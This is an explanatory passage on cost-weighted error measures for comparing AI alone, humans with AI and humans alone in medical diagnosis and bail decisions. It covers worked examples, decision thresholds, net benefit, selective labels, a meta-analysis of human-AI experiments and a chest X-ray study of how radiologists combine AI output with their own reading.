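# Cost-weighted error measures for human-AI decisions in diagnosis and bail

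## Error costs and how they are weighted

A cost-weighted error measure scores a decision-maker by the harm its mistakes do, whereas plain accuracy only counts the mistakes. Statisticians, medical researchers and computer scientists have each developed such measures, and most use the same simple arithmetic.

An AI system can estimate the probability that a patient has cancer, or that a defendant will fail to appear in court if released before trial. A hospital or court can act on that estimate directly (AI alone), show it to a doctor or judge who makes the final decision (human with AI), or let the doctor or judge decide without it (human alone). The arrangement with the fewest mistakes may still produce more of the rare and very harmful ones, so a less accurate arrangement may sometimes be better.

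### Four outcomes and a cost ratio

A yes-or-no decision has four possible outcomes. In diagnosis, a true positive is a sick patient called sick, and a true negative is a healthy patient called healthy. A false negative, or miss, occurs when a sick patient is called healthy or when a judge releases a person who then commits a crime or fails to appear. A false positive, or false alarm, occurs when a healthy patient is called sick or when a judge imposes bail or detention on a person who would have caused no harm. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the disease or bad outcome is present.

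Suppose 10,000 patients are tested and 100 of them are sick, a base rate of 1%. The AI alone misses 20 of the 100 and raises 300 false alarms. A doctor who decides after seeing the AI's output misses 10 but raises 500 false alarms. The last column of the table shows a policy that uses neither a doctor nor the AI.

| | AI alone | Human with AI | Call everyone healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 90 | 0 |
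| False negatives (misses) | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| False positives (false alarms) | 300 | 500 | 0 |
| True negatives | 9,600 | 9,400 | 9,900 |
| Accuracy | 96.8% | 94.9% | 99.0% |

The AI is more accurate than the team of doctor and AI, but the most accurate policy in the table is to diagnose nobody. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the rarer the disease, the more easily such a policy outscores a useful model on accuracy.

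What the table lacks is a price for each kind of error. The cost ratio, k, is the cost of one false negative divided by the cost of one false positive. "Cost" covers any harm, whether or not anyone can put money on it. With the false alarm as the unit, the expected cost per case is

expected cost = (k × misses + false alarms) / cases.

For the 10,000 patients, the total error cost is 20k + 300 for the AI alone and 10k + 500 for the human with AI. These are equal at k = 20 because, as the table shows, the doctor and AI together find 10 more sick patients than the AI alone but raise 200 more false alarms, or 20 for each extra patient found. Anyone who thinks a miss is worse than 20 false alarms should prefer the team, even though it is less accurate. At k = 50, the totals are 1,300 for the AI alone and 1,000 for the team.

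Measuring accuracy is equivalent to setting k to 1, which weights both kinds of error equally. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) set out this equivalence in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* and apply it to criminal sentencing, where a system optimised for accuracy treats a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. At the two conferences not about health, accuracy was the most common measure, used in more than half of the papers.

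The formula assigns zero cost to a correct decision, although a correctly diagnosed patient still goes through treatment. Each cost is therefore the extra harm an error causes compared with the right decision for the same patient. This convention can mislead only when the two decision-makers face different groups of patients. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, rejected a widely used table of loan costs because its entries had no common baseline. The bank's assets must differ by 8 units between the two sets of four customers he compared, but the table gave a difference of 6.

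A single k is a simplification in another way, since real errors come in more than two grades of harm.

### The price of human time

A fair comparison also has to count the doctors' time against the team. If one review counts as 0.02 false alarms, fifty reviews are as burdensome as one healthy patient wrongly called sick. Reviewing 10,000 patients then adds 200 to the team's total, which becomes 10k + 700. The ranking now flips at k = 40. At k = 50 the team's total is still lower, at 1,200 against 1,300, but counting the reviews removes most of its advantage.

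The same calculation can be reversed to find the highest review cost that the team's savings would cover. At k = 20 this limit is zero, because the team saves nothing. At k = 50 the team saves the equivalent of 300 false alarms over 10,000 cases, so the limit is 0.03 false alarms per review. An institution can therefore justify more human time when a miss has a higher cost.

Delegation is a rule that sends each case to the AI alone, to a human alone or to a human with AI, so people need not spend time on every case. If the doctor in the example could achieve the same result by reviewing only the 1,000 most ambiguous patients, the reviews would cost 20 instead of 200, and the flip would come at k = 22. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested a similar rule on 15 public datasets, from credit default to mammography.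 Their system handled the clear cases and passed the ambiguous ones to a simulated reviewer. When they raised the cost of a miss from 5 to 50 times that of a false alarm, the break-even price of one review rose from 0.82 to 4.35. Under their standard settings, the system produced savings only when they assumed that the reviewer erred in fewer than 18% of cases. The simulation cannot show whether real reviewers do that well on the hardest cases.

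### The threshold that minimises cost

An AI system of this kind produces a probability, and somebody has to choose the decision threshold, the predicted probability above which the system or person acts. Once k is known, the best threshold follows from comparing two risks. Take a patient who is sick with probability p. Calling the patient healthy produces a miss with probability p, at an expected cost of p × k. Calling the patient sick produces a false alarm with probability 1 − p, at an expected cost of 1 − p. Acting is the cheaper choice when

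p × k > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1/(1 + k).

The threshold is 50% when k = 1, 20% when k = 4, 10% when k = 9, and just below 2% when k = 50. A doctor who accepts k = 50 should therefore act on a patient who is 97% likely to be healthy. Banks routinely make the same kind of decision. In Elkan's example, a bank can reasonably refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

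The formula requires calibrated probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk, about one in ten is sick. If 15% of those patients are actually sick, a threshold of 10% on the model's scale is too high.

The formula can also be used to calculate the cost ratio implied by a threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on the evaluation of diagnostic tests, describes a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, and would decline below that. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries, asked when a suspected ovarian cancer justifies advanced surgery, supported thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to values of k from 19 down to 1.5. The choice of ratio is even more contested in criminal justice,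 because the two errors harm different people.

### Net benefit

Medical studies usually make the cost comparison under another name. Decision curve analysis is a method for judging whether a prediction model leads to better treatment decisions, and its measure is net benefit. With n patients and a threshold t,

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t).

If t is the cost-minimising threshold 1/(1 + k), then t/(1 − t) is 1/k. Net benefit is therefore the number of sick patients found minus 1/k for each false alarm. At k = 50, the AI alone scores 80 − 300/50 = 74 per 10,000 patients and the human with AI scores 90 − 500/50 = 80. The gap of 6, measured in patients found, is the earlier gap of 300, measured in false alarms, divided by 50.

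This is no coincidence of the numbers. True positives are the sick patients minus the misses, and substituting that into the formula gives

net benefit = base rate − expected cost/k.

Two decision-makers who face the same patients share the base rate and the cost ratio, so the one with the lower expected cost always has the higher net benefit. Flores and colleagues prove the general version by showing that net benefit equals the base rate minus L/(1 − c), where L is the expected loss and c = 1/(1 + k) is the relative cost of a false alarm.

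A perfect decision-maker's net benefit equals the base rate, here 0.01, rather than 1, which *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) lists as a disadvantage. Net benefits are therefore hard to compare between hospitals with different shares of sick patients. But the measure has a natural zero, the score for treating nobody. Treating everybody scores 100 − 9,900/50 = −98 per 10,000 at k = 50, which is worse than treating nobody. A decision curve plots the net benefit of a model and of these two simple policies across a range of thresholds, so readers who disagree about k can each look up the result at the threshold that matches their own value.

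The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Van Calster and colleagues applied it to data from 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, which implies k = 9, it missed 20 cancers and raised 164 false alarms. The expected cost was (9 × 20 + 164)/894, equivalent to about 0.38 false alarms per woman, and the net benefit was 0.44. They then kept k at 9 and found that the expected cost was lowest at a threshold of 6%, where it was 0.35. The 10% threshold was therefore too high for these patients, which became clear only when other thresholds were tested. The most likely reason is that the model was miscalibrated: 23% more women had cancer than its probabilities implied.

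### What a lower threshold does to the case for a human

The worked example has kept the AI at one threshold throughout, and changing it could change the result. Suppose someone lowers the threshold until the AI misses 10 patients, the same number as the team, and this produces 450 false alarms. The AI then costs 10k + 450, while the team costs 10k + 500, or 10k + 700 with the doctor's time. The AI's cost is therefore lower for every value of k.

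| Total cost for 10,000 patients | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 40 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, original threshold | 500 | 700 | 1,100 | 1,300 |
| AI alone, lower threshold | 550 | 650 | 850 | 950 |
| Human with AI, time not counted | 600 | 700 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Human with AI, time counted | 800 | 900 | 1,100 | 1,200 |

At k = 50, the team beat the AI only because the AI's threshold was set too high. The doctor made the decisions more cautious, but lowering the AI's threshold does the same with less weighted error. The lower threshold flags 160 more patients, of whom 10 are sick, or one in 16. By the threshold formula, acting on patients with that risk reduces weighted error when k exceeds 15.

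I would call this objection decisive against any argument that runs from "misses are very costly" straight to "keep a human in the decision".

There can still be a case for including a human, because the figure of 450 depends on how well the AI ranks the patients. If the AI had raised 800 false alarms to find the ten extra patients, the team would have been the lowest-cost option at every k above 20, before counting the doctor's time. Researchers show this trade-off with an ROC curve, which plots the share of sick patients found against the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. When the curves of two systems cross, each system is better at some cost ratios. *Cost Curves* (2006) uses this point to argue against single-number summaries of performance. A study that reports the AI's results at only one threshold does not show whether the team would do better than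 the AI at other thresholds.

Lowering the threshold also has a limit, because it only adds the next most suspicious patients in the AI's own ranking. It cannot pick out a sick patient whom the AI ranks among the healthiest. A person can, if they have information that the AI lacks or make mistakes on different patients. Suppose that a doctor working with the AI at its lower setting catches five of the ten remaining patients but raises 100 more false alarms. This team costs 5k + 550 and beats the AI above k = 20, or above k = 60 if the doctor reviews everyone at the earlier review cost. Here a high cost ratio does support human involvement, because the doctor finds sick patients whom the AI misses at that setting.

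Doctors sometimes have information that a model lacks. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) built a model of heart attack risk from the records of a large hospital's emergency department. Doctors could see patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity, but the model did not include them. When they added the tracings for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients. Once a hospital gives the model the tracings, doctors need some other information to have an advantage over it.

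Evidence on whether humans and AI make different errors is less encouraging, though it comes from people checking AI outputs, not from clinics or courts. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that the AI was wrong and the humans right on only 8.9% of items, and that combining their judgements raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and found more room for improvement. But people given the forms of assistance being tested corrected the AI's errors less often, even where their overall accuracy rose. This fits automation bias, the tendency to give an AI's output too much weight. A rise in the team's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the person is catching the AI's errors. Neither study weights errors by cost,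 though, and a few corrections could matter a lot if they prevented the worst misses.

### Selective labels

All of these sums require a complete error table. Often nobody can fill one in, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty and uses bail as its leading example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant.

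Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and detains the other 300. Of those released, 100 commit a crime or fail to appear, and these are the judge's misses. The judge's false alarms are the detained defendants who would have done neither, and no record shows how many there are. An algorithm that would have detained more of the 700 is easy to score because the court knows how each of them behaved. But the records can't show whether an algorithm that agrees with the judge except for releasing 60 of the 300 would do better or worse. If each miss counts as 10 false alarms (k = 10), the algorithm could be anywhere from 600 false alarms worse than the judge, if all 60 would have committed a crime or failed to appear, to 60 better, if none would have.

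*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), a commentary on a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, gives the general rule. Each person whom the human detains and the AI would release adds 1 + k to the width of the uncertain range, measured in false alarms, where k is the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm. The range therefore widens as misses are given more weight.

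Comparing a judge alone with a judge who sees the AI's output is easier, provided a court assigns cases to the two arrangements at random. Both groups then contain, on average, the same share of people who would offend or abscond if released. Nobody knows that share, but it cancels when we subtract one group's errors from the other's. Suppose judges without the AI release 700 of 1,000 defendants, with 100 misses, and judges with it release 720 of 1,000, with 95 misses. The second group has 5 fewer misses, so it must detain 5 more people who would have offended or absconded. It detains 20 fewer people overall, so it has 25 fewer false alarms. This assumes that a defendant's behaviour depends on the decision and not on how the judge reached it. Without further assumptions, such a trial can narrow the range for the AI alone but cannot give a single figure, because the AI never actually releases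 anyone.

Outcomes are also missing in medicine wherever a doctor decides who gets a test. In the emergency department that Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied, doctors tested for a heart attack in only 3% of visits, and the test results don't show how many of the untested patients were sick. The researchers' model learned from the tested patients, and its predictions for the untested were far too high. In the held-out data, doctors had found 266 positive cases. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied another 2,738 among the high-risk untested patients, and counting those as cases the doctors missed would have made the AI look excellent.

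Researchers can use outside knowledge to reduce the problems caused by missing outcomes. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, use the known prevalence of a disease, which limits how many untested people can be sick. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) instead obtains exact answers by assuming that the recorded data explain who got tested. That assumption fails whenever the doctor acts on something missing from the record, such as how ill the patient looks. Such unrecorded information might be what justifies involving a doctor.

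Medicine allows a check that bail does not, because an untreated disease tends to show itself later, while detention prevents anyone from seeing whether the defendant would have returned to court voluntarily. Mullainathan and Obermeyer followed the untested patients for 30 days and counted deaths and serious heart problems. The overall rate was 1.1%, below the 2% at which clinical guidelines call for considering a test, but it was 15.6% among the 0.15% of untested patients with the highest predicted risk. Doctors had missed some heart attacks, though many fewer than the model's raw predictions implied. The 15.6% may be too low because, apart from deaths, the researchers could count only problems in patients who returned to the same hospital system.

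## The review of 106 human-AI experiments

Most laboratory experiments on people working with AI avoid the problem of missing outcomes because the researchers choose tasks whose right answers they already know, so they can score the human alone, the AI alone and the human with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments in a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*

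The review covered papers from three databases, published between January 2020 and June 2023. A paper qualified only if it reported a performance score for all three arrangements, with enough detail to work out how much the scores varied. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. Many experiments tested several kinds of AI help or used several measures, so the 106 experiments produced 370 comparisons, or effect sizes. Participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

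### Synergy and augmentation

The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result into Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two average scores in standard deviations:

g = correction × (average score of human with AI − average score of baseline) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between participants. The correction is slightly below 1 because differences tend to come out too large in small samples. If people average 70% correct without AI and 75% with it, and the standard deviation is 10 points, g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

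The result depends on the baseline. Augmentation compares the human-AI combination with the human alone. Synergy compares it with the human alone or the AI alone, whichever scored better. Average augmentation was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), and average synergy was −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). On average, people performed better with AI help than without it, but not as well as the better of the two working alone.

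When an AI could make a decision alone, the right way to judge whether to keep a person involved is to compare the human with AI against the AI alone. Neither baseline quite fits that question, but the paper's supplement also reports this comparison.

| Human with AI compared with | All 370 effects | AI better alone (249) | Human better alone (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.54 | 0.46 |
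| Human alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.53 | 2.20 |

Where the AI was better alone, the first and last rows show the same comparison. Their figures differ slightly because each row uses a separate statistical model. The overall figure of 0.30 in the last row is not statistically distinguishable from zero. It averages cases where adding a person to a stronger AI lowered performance with cases where adding a person to a weaker AI raised it greatly.

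Two of the three tasks run by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) illustrate the pattern. All three used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI systems. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When it was identifying birds in images, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, but the meta-analysis did not test this hypothesis.

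Average synergy was −0.27 in tasks where people chose between options or gave a number, as doctors and judges often do. It was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. The results varied far more than chance would explain, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital or court.

### Why average accuracy cannot settle the question

Of the 370 effects, 315 come from decision tasks that the researchers scored by accuracy, which weights a miss and a false alarm equally. The human with AI was more accurate than the AI alone in 165 of these and less accurate in the other 150. Either group could include cases where the person prevented the most harmful errors and cases where the person added to them.

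The hotel reviews show how much is missing. In 1,000 reviews, the AI alone makes about 270 errors and the human with AI about 310. Count a fake review that passes as genuine as a miss. If the human with AI has d fewer misses than the AI, there must be d + 40 more false alarms to reach the higher total. The human with AI then has the lower error cost when

k × d > d + 40, which is the same as k > 1 + 40/d.

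If including the human prevents 50 misses, it is worthwhile when a miss is weighted more than 1.8 times as heavily as a false alarm. If it prevents 5, the ratio must exceed 9. If it prevents none, no ratio of 1 or more favours including the human. The published accuracies are compatible with all three cases. Even in the first two, lowering the AI's decision threshold might prevent the same misses with fewer extra false alarms.

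Converting accuracy into Hedges' g removes still more information. A gap of 1 percentage point with a standard deviation of 2 points gives a g of about 0.5, and so does a gap of 5 points with a standard deviation of 10, even though the second gap represents five times as many errors.

Rare errors may also never come up in an experiment. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) and found a median of 30 trials per participant. If a severe error is possible in only one case in 100, a random set of 30 cases has a 74% chance of containing no such case.

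### The referee's objection and the proposed measure

A referee raised the problem of rare errors before publication. The first version of the paper reviewed only 25 papers and used a ratio of average scores instead of Hedges' g, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a file of referees' reports and authors' replies. The referee, an expert in AI and its applications, accepted that algorithms can outperform people on average at bail predictions and radiology, but argued that institutions still insist on human involvement "because we are worried about tail performance", meaning errors in unusual cases. A ratio of averages does not measure tail performance. In May 2023 the journal's editor asked the authors to consider how their test could account for situations where even rare errors matter.

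The authors dropped the ratio and answered the objection in two ways. First, they pointed to the comparison with the human alone, which they then called "weak synergy" and later renamed "augmentation" after another referee observed that the AI typically gains nothing from the arrangement. The published paper describes augmentation as appropriate for high-stakes settings.

This answers only part of the referee's objection. If the law requires a judge to decide, the AI alone is not an option, and augmentation is the right comparison. But the referee was explaining why institutions do not let the AI decide alone, and augmentation does not account for how the AI performs alone. A doctor who never catches any of the AI's worst errors can still show high augmentation because the AI is better than the doctor.

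Their second answer was a new paragraph that deals with the objection more directly. It gives radiology diagnoses and bail predictions as examples of settings where relatively rare errors may be extremely costly, and it suggests "composite performance measures that incorporate the expected costs of various kinds of errors". Expected cost, as defined in the previous section, is such a measure. The paragraph adds that even where an AI is more accurate and cheaper, including people may be desirable if they can reduce the number of rare but very undesirable errors. The referee had written that human supervision can protect against such errors, but offered no evidence that it does.

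Vaccaro and colleagues did not calculate a composite measure for any of the 106 experiments, and they could not have done so from only the averages and standard deviations they collected.

What separate counts of misses and false alarms would have to show follows from a classification in Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*. They sort cases by whether the person's own judgement, the AI's output and the final decision were each right or wrong. Compared with the AI alone, a person helps when the AI is wrong and the final decision is right, and does harm when the AI is right and the final decision is wrong. Accuracy rises if the first kind of case is more common. Once errors have costs, the person is worth including if

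k × (misses corrected − misses introduced) + (false alarms corrected − false alarms introduced) > cost of the person's time,

with the time measured in false alarms. A person who spoils more of the AI's decisions than they correct can still pass this test, provided that the corrections are mostly misses and k is high.

The rule for combining the two judgements also affects which errors occur. One rule that Campagner and colleagues analyse is to call a patient sick whenever either the doctor or the AI does. Compared with using the AI alone, this can reduce misses and increase false alarms, but never the reverse. Requiring both to agree before calling a patient sick has the opposite effect. A hospital that worries mainly about misses could therefore let doctors add positive findings to the AI's but not delete them, and accept more false alarms.

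In most real settings, though, the person is free to follow the AI or overrule it. Campagner and colleagues examined seven clinical case studies and describe a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI makes people less likely to correct it, so the condition is hardest to meet where the AI is strongest. They also found that a human with AI could outperform either alone despite automation bias, if the human's errors and the AI's were unrelated enough. They measured success by accuracy, without cost weights.

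### Later reviews

Two later analyses update the original findings, but neither separates the types of error. Berger and colleagues asked whether people in the original experiments could have learned when the AI was reliable. Participants learned the right answer after each case in only 10 of the 74 studies. Where people received both this feedback and explanations of the AI's output, average synergy was 0.30, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. With explanations but no feedback, it was −0.31. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. Even if feedback helps, bail judges could get only part of it because of selective labels.

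The other, a successor to the original review, uses AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) restricted it to generative AI, which produces text or images. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Augmentation was 0.53 and synergy −0.35, so the newer systems had not changed the overall pattern. Only 171 of the effects included a score for the AI alone.

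Medical reviews are more informative about errors because they usually report two rates. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients a clinician calls sick, and specificity is the share of healthy patients a clinician calls healthy. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, pooled 23 studies in which clinicians read scans with and without AI. With AI, sensitivity rose from 67% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%. That means 12 fewer missed cancers per 100 patients with cancer and 5 fewer false alarms per 100 patients without it. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026) also reports gains in both rates across 20 datasets, of 13 percentage points in sensitivity and 2 in specificity.

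When both kinds of error fall, expected cost falls at every cost ratio, not counting any extra reading time. This is good evidence for giving clinicians AI help. But it is again evidence of augmentation, and it does not show whether the clinicians reduced the AI's errors. Zhao and colleagues excluded studies that only compared AI with clinicians, and they had concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies they reviewed.

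*Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (2026) does cover all three arrangements. The table applies its pooled rates to 1,000 imaginary patients, 200 of whom have a fracture. Costs are measured in false alarms and exclude the readers' time.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Misses | False alarms | Cost at k = 1 | Cost at k = 4 | Cost at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
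| Human alone | 83% | 93% | 34 | 56 | 90 | 192 | 396 |
| AI alone | 89% | 92% | 22 | 64 | 86 | 152 | 284 |
| Human with AI | 88% | 93% | 24 | 56 | 80 | 152 | 296 |

The human with AI makes the fewest errors overall, but the AI alone has a lower weighted error once a miss counts more than 4 false alarms. Weighting misses heavily therefore favors leaving the person out here, the reverse of what the referee expected. The finding is fragile, because only three studies tested readers with AI help and a difference of 1 percentage point is well within the margin of error. Sensitivity also gives every missed fracture the same weight, from a cracked rib to a broken neck.

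AI help can reduce misses but increase false alarms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection* (2026), a review of AI for finding tooth decay, describes a trial in which 23 dentists read the same 24 X-rays, some with AI prompts and some without. The prompts raised sensitivity from 44% to 76% but lowered specificity from 96% to 85%. If one in ten of the sites examined is decayed, the prompts reduce expected cost only if a miss is weighted more than about three times as heavily as a false alarm. In a second trial, AI help raised sensitivity with no significant change in specificity, but the dentists also chose invasive treatment more often. The cost of a false alarm depends on what the dentist does next, since drilling a healthy tooth does more harm than examining it again.

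## Radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI

The pooled reviews could not weight individual errors by cost, because most experiments published only averages. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had the individual decisions of 227 professional radiologists. They compared all three arrangements, estimated how heavily the radiologists weighted a miss against a false alarm, and included the cost of the radiologists' time. They concluded that when errors are expensive, about half of the cases should go to a radiologist, usually one who has not seen the AI's output.

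### The experiment

Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. They diagnosed cases drawn from a set of 324 past patients of Stanford University's health system. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 algorithm trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each condition on a list. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and looked at 50 examples of its output.

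Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologist also saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, meaning the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This gave four conditions: X-ray only, X-ray with AI, X-ray with history, and X-ray with both. The history matters because radiologists normally have it and the AI does not. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung could be pus, fluid or blood, but a persistent cough makes pneumonia the more likely explanation.

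Radiologists differ widely in skill, so comparing a group that had the AI with one that did not would have required a very large sample, and radiologists are expensive to hire. The researchers instead used three designs in which each radiologist worked in several conditions.

| | Radiologists | Readings each | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 159 | 60 | 15 different patients in each condition, with no patient repeated |
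| Design 2 | 33 | 240 | The same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| Design 3 | 35 | 100 | The same 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it |

Design 1 avoids any effect of memory, but it cannot show how one radiologist's opinion of one patient changes when the AI's output appears. Design 2 can, if two weeks is long enough to forget the AI's earlier advice. Two weeks seems to have been long enough, because radiologists' assessments moved towards the AI's probability when they could see it, but not when they had seen it in a previous session. In Design 3, radiologists made their first diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, so they had no advice to remember, but a second look at an X-ray might change a diagnosis by itself.

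The radiologists gave a probability for each condition and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a clouded area of lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

To decide who was right, the researchers asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai hospital in New York to read all 324 cases with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average of their five probabilities was above 50%. By this standard, the radiologists' follow-up decisions were correct 73% of the time.

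### Accuracy and the effect of AI help

Agarwal and colleagues first compared the AI with the radiologists by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The AUC is the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with the finding than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's unaided probability with the AI's scored 0.88, so the radiologists knew something that the AI did not.

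An AUC has no cost weights and counts every wrongly ordered pair of patients equally. It also involves no decision threshold, so it cannot show how many misses or false alarms a reader would produce, but it does show whether there is information worth combining.

In practice, the radiologists did not achieve that gain. The researchers measured performance by the distance between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict. A radiologist who assigns a 30% probability to a finding that the specialists judged absent is off by 0.30. With only the X-ray, the average distance was 0.226. Adding clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4.0%. Adding the AI's output increased it by 0.003, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and made each reading about 4% slower. A cash bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference.

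Seeing the AI's output moved radiologists' probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's. This improved some readings and worsened others, and the effects cancelled out on average. When the AI put the probability of a finding below 20%, seeing it brought radiologists' probabilities closer to the standard. When the AI's probability was in the middle of the range, seeing it made radiologists' probabilities less accurate and their follow-up decisions more often wrong. AI help also improved the readings of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that a finding was absent.

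Extra information should never make people's decisions worse on average if they use it correctly, because they can ignore it when it is useless. The losses therefore suggest that the radiologists made a mistake in combining the AI's opinion with their own.

### Two mistakes in combining evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is simplest in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50% and negative below it. Agarwal and colleagues modelled a radiologist's revised opinion as

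log-odds with AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × own log-odds.

A perfect reasoner has b and d both equal to 1, and counts as evidence from the AI only what it adds to what the radiologist has already noticed. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, with b estimated at 0.26 and d at 0.88. The paper calls this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. The radiologists also treated the AI's probability as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image.

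Suppose that 15% of patients have an opacity, which is close to the base rate in the study. A radiologist looks at an X-ray with a hazy patch and puts the probability at 30%, a log-odds of −0.85. The AI says 50%, a log-odds of 0. A radiologist who treats the AI as a separate test compares its 50% with the 15% base rate, whose log-odds is −1.73, and counts the difference of 1.73 as evidence for an opacity. With the estimated weights, the revised log-odds is

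0.26 × 1.73 + 0.88 × (−0.85) = −0.30,

a probability of about 43%.

But the AI's 50% may mostly reflect the hazy patch that the radiologist has already taken into account. If the AI usually gives a higher probability when such a patch is a real opacity, 50% is mild evidence against an opacity. Suppose only 25% of patients with these two estimates have an opacity. The radiologist should then have lowered the estimate from 30% to 25%, but instead raised it to 43%. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for following up is 33%, so the AI's output led the radiologist to switch from correctly not following up to incorrectly following up.

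Trusting the AI more would have made this worse. The radiologist would have reported 71% with b and d both set to 1 and the AI still treated as a separate test. Under-weighting alone is comparatively harmless. A radiologist who judged the AI's evidence correctly but gave it too little weight would adjust their estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision that changed would change for the better. The researchers prove this for d = 1. Training radiologists to rely more on an AI could therefore make their decisions worse unless they also learn how much its evidence overlaps with their own.

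To test the model's prediction, the researchers sorted readings by what the AI's output should have meant and what it would mean to someone who treated it as a separate test.

| AI's evidence if treated as a separate test | Share of readings | Change in distance from the standard with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no stronger than it should be | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but too strong | 52.4% | +0.032 |
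| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

AI help produced a large improvement in a quarter of the readings and a smaller loss in the rest. Weighted by their shares of the readings, the three effects add up to about 0.002, which is why the average effect was close to zero.

The evidence for under-weighting is weaker than the evidence that radiologists treat the AI as independent. Some of the under-weighting may reflect how radiologists use a probability scale. When the researchers adjusted the unaided probabilities to match how often findings were present, the estimates of b and d became nearly equal, at 0.60 and 0.64. The model in which radiologists treat the AI as independent still fitted better than the alternatives.

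The mistakes also varied between radiologists, and 48% of radiologists did improve with AI help. Later work that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts which radiologists improve, though those with a realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more. A hospital therefore could not count on a benefit from giving the AI to its junior staff.

### Pricing the errors and the radiologist's time

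So far, misses and false alarms have counted equally. To weight them, the researchers assigned each a separate cost. The probability at which a radiologist tends to recommend follow-up implies a ratio between the two costs, so the researchers inferred the costs from each radiologist's threshold rather than asking for them.

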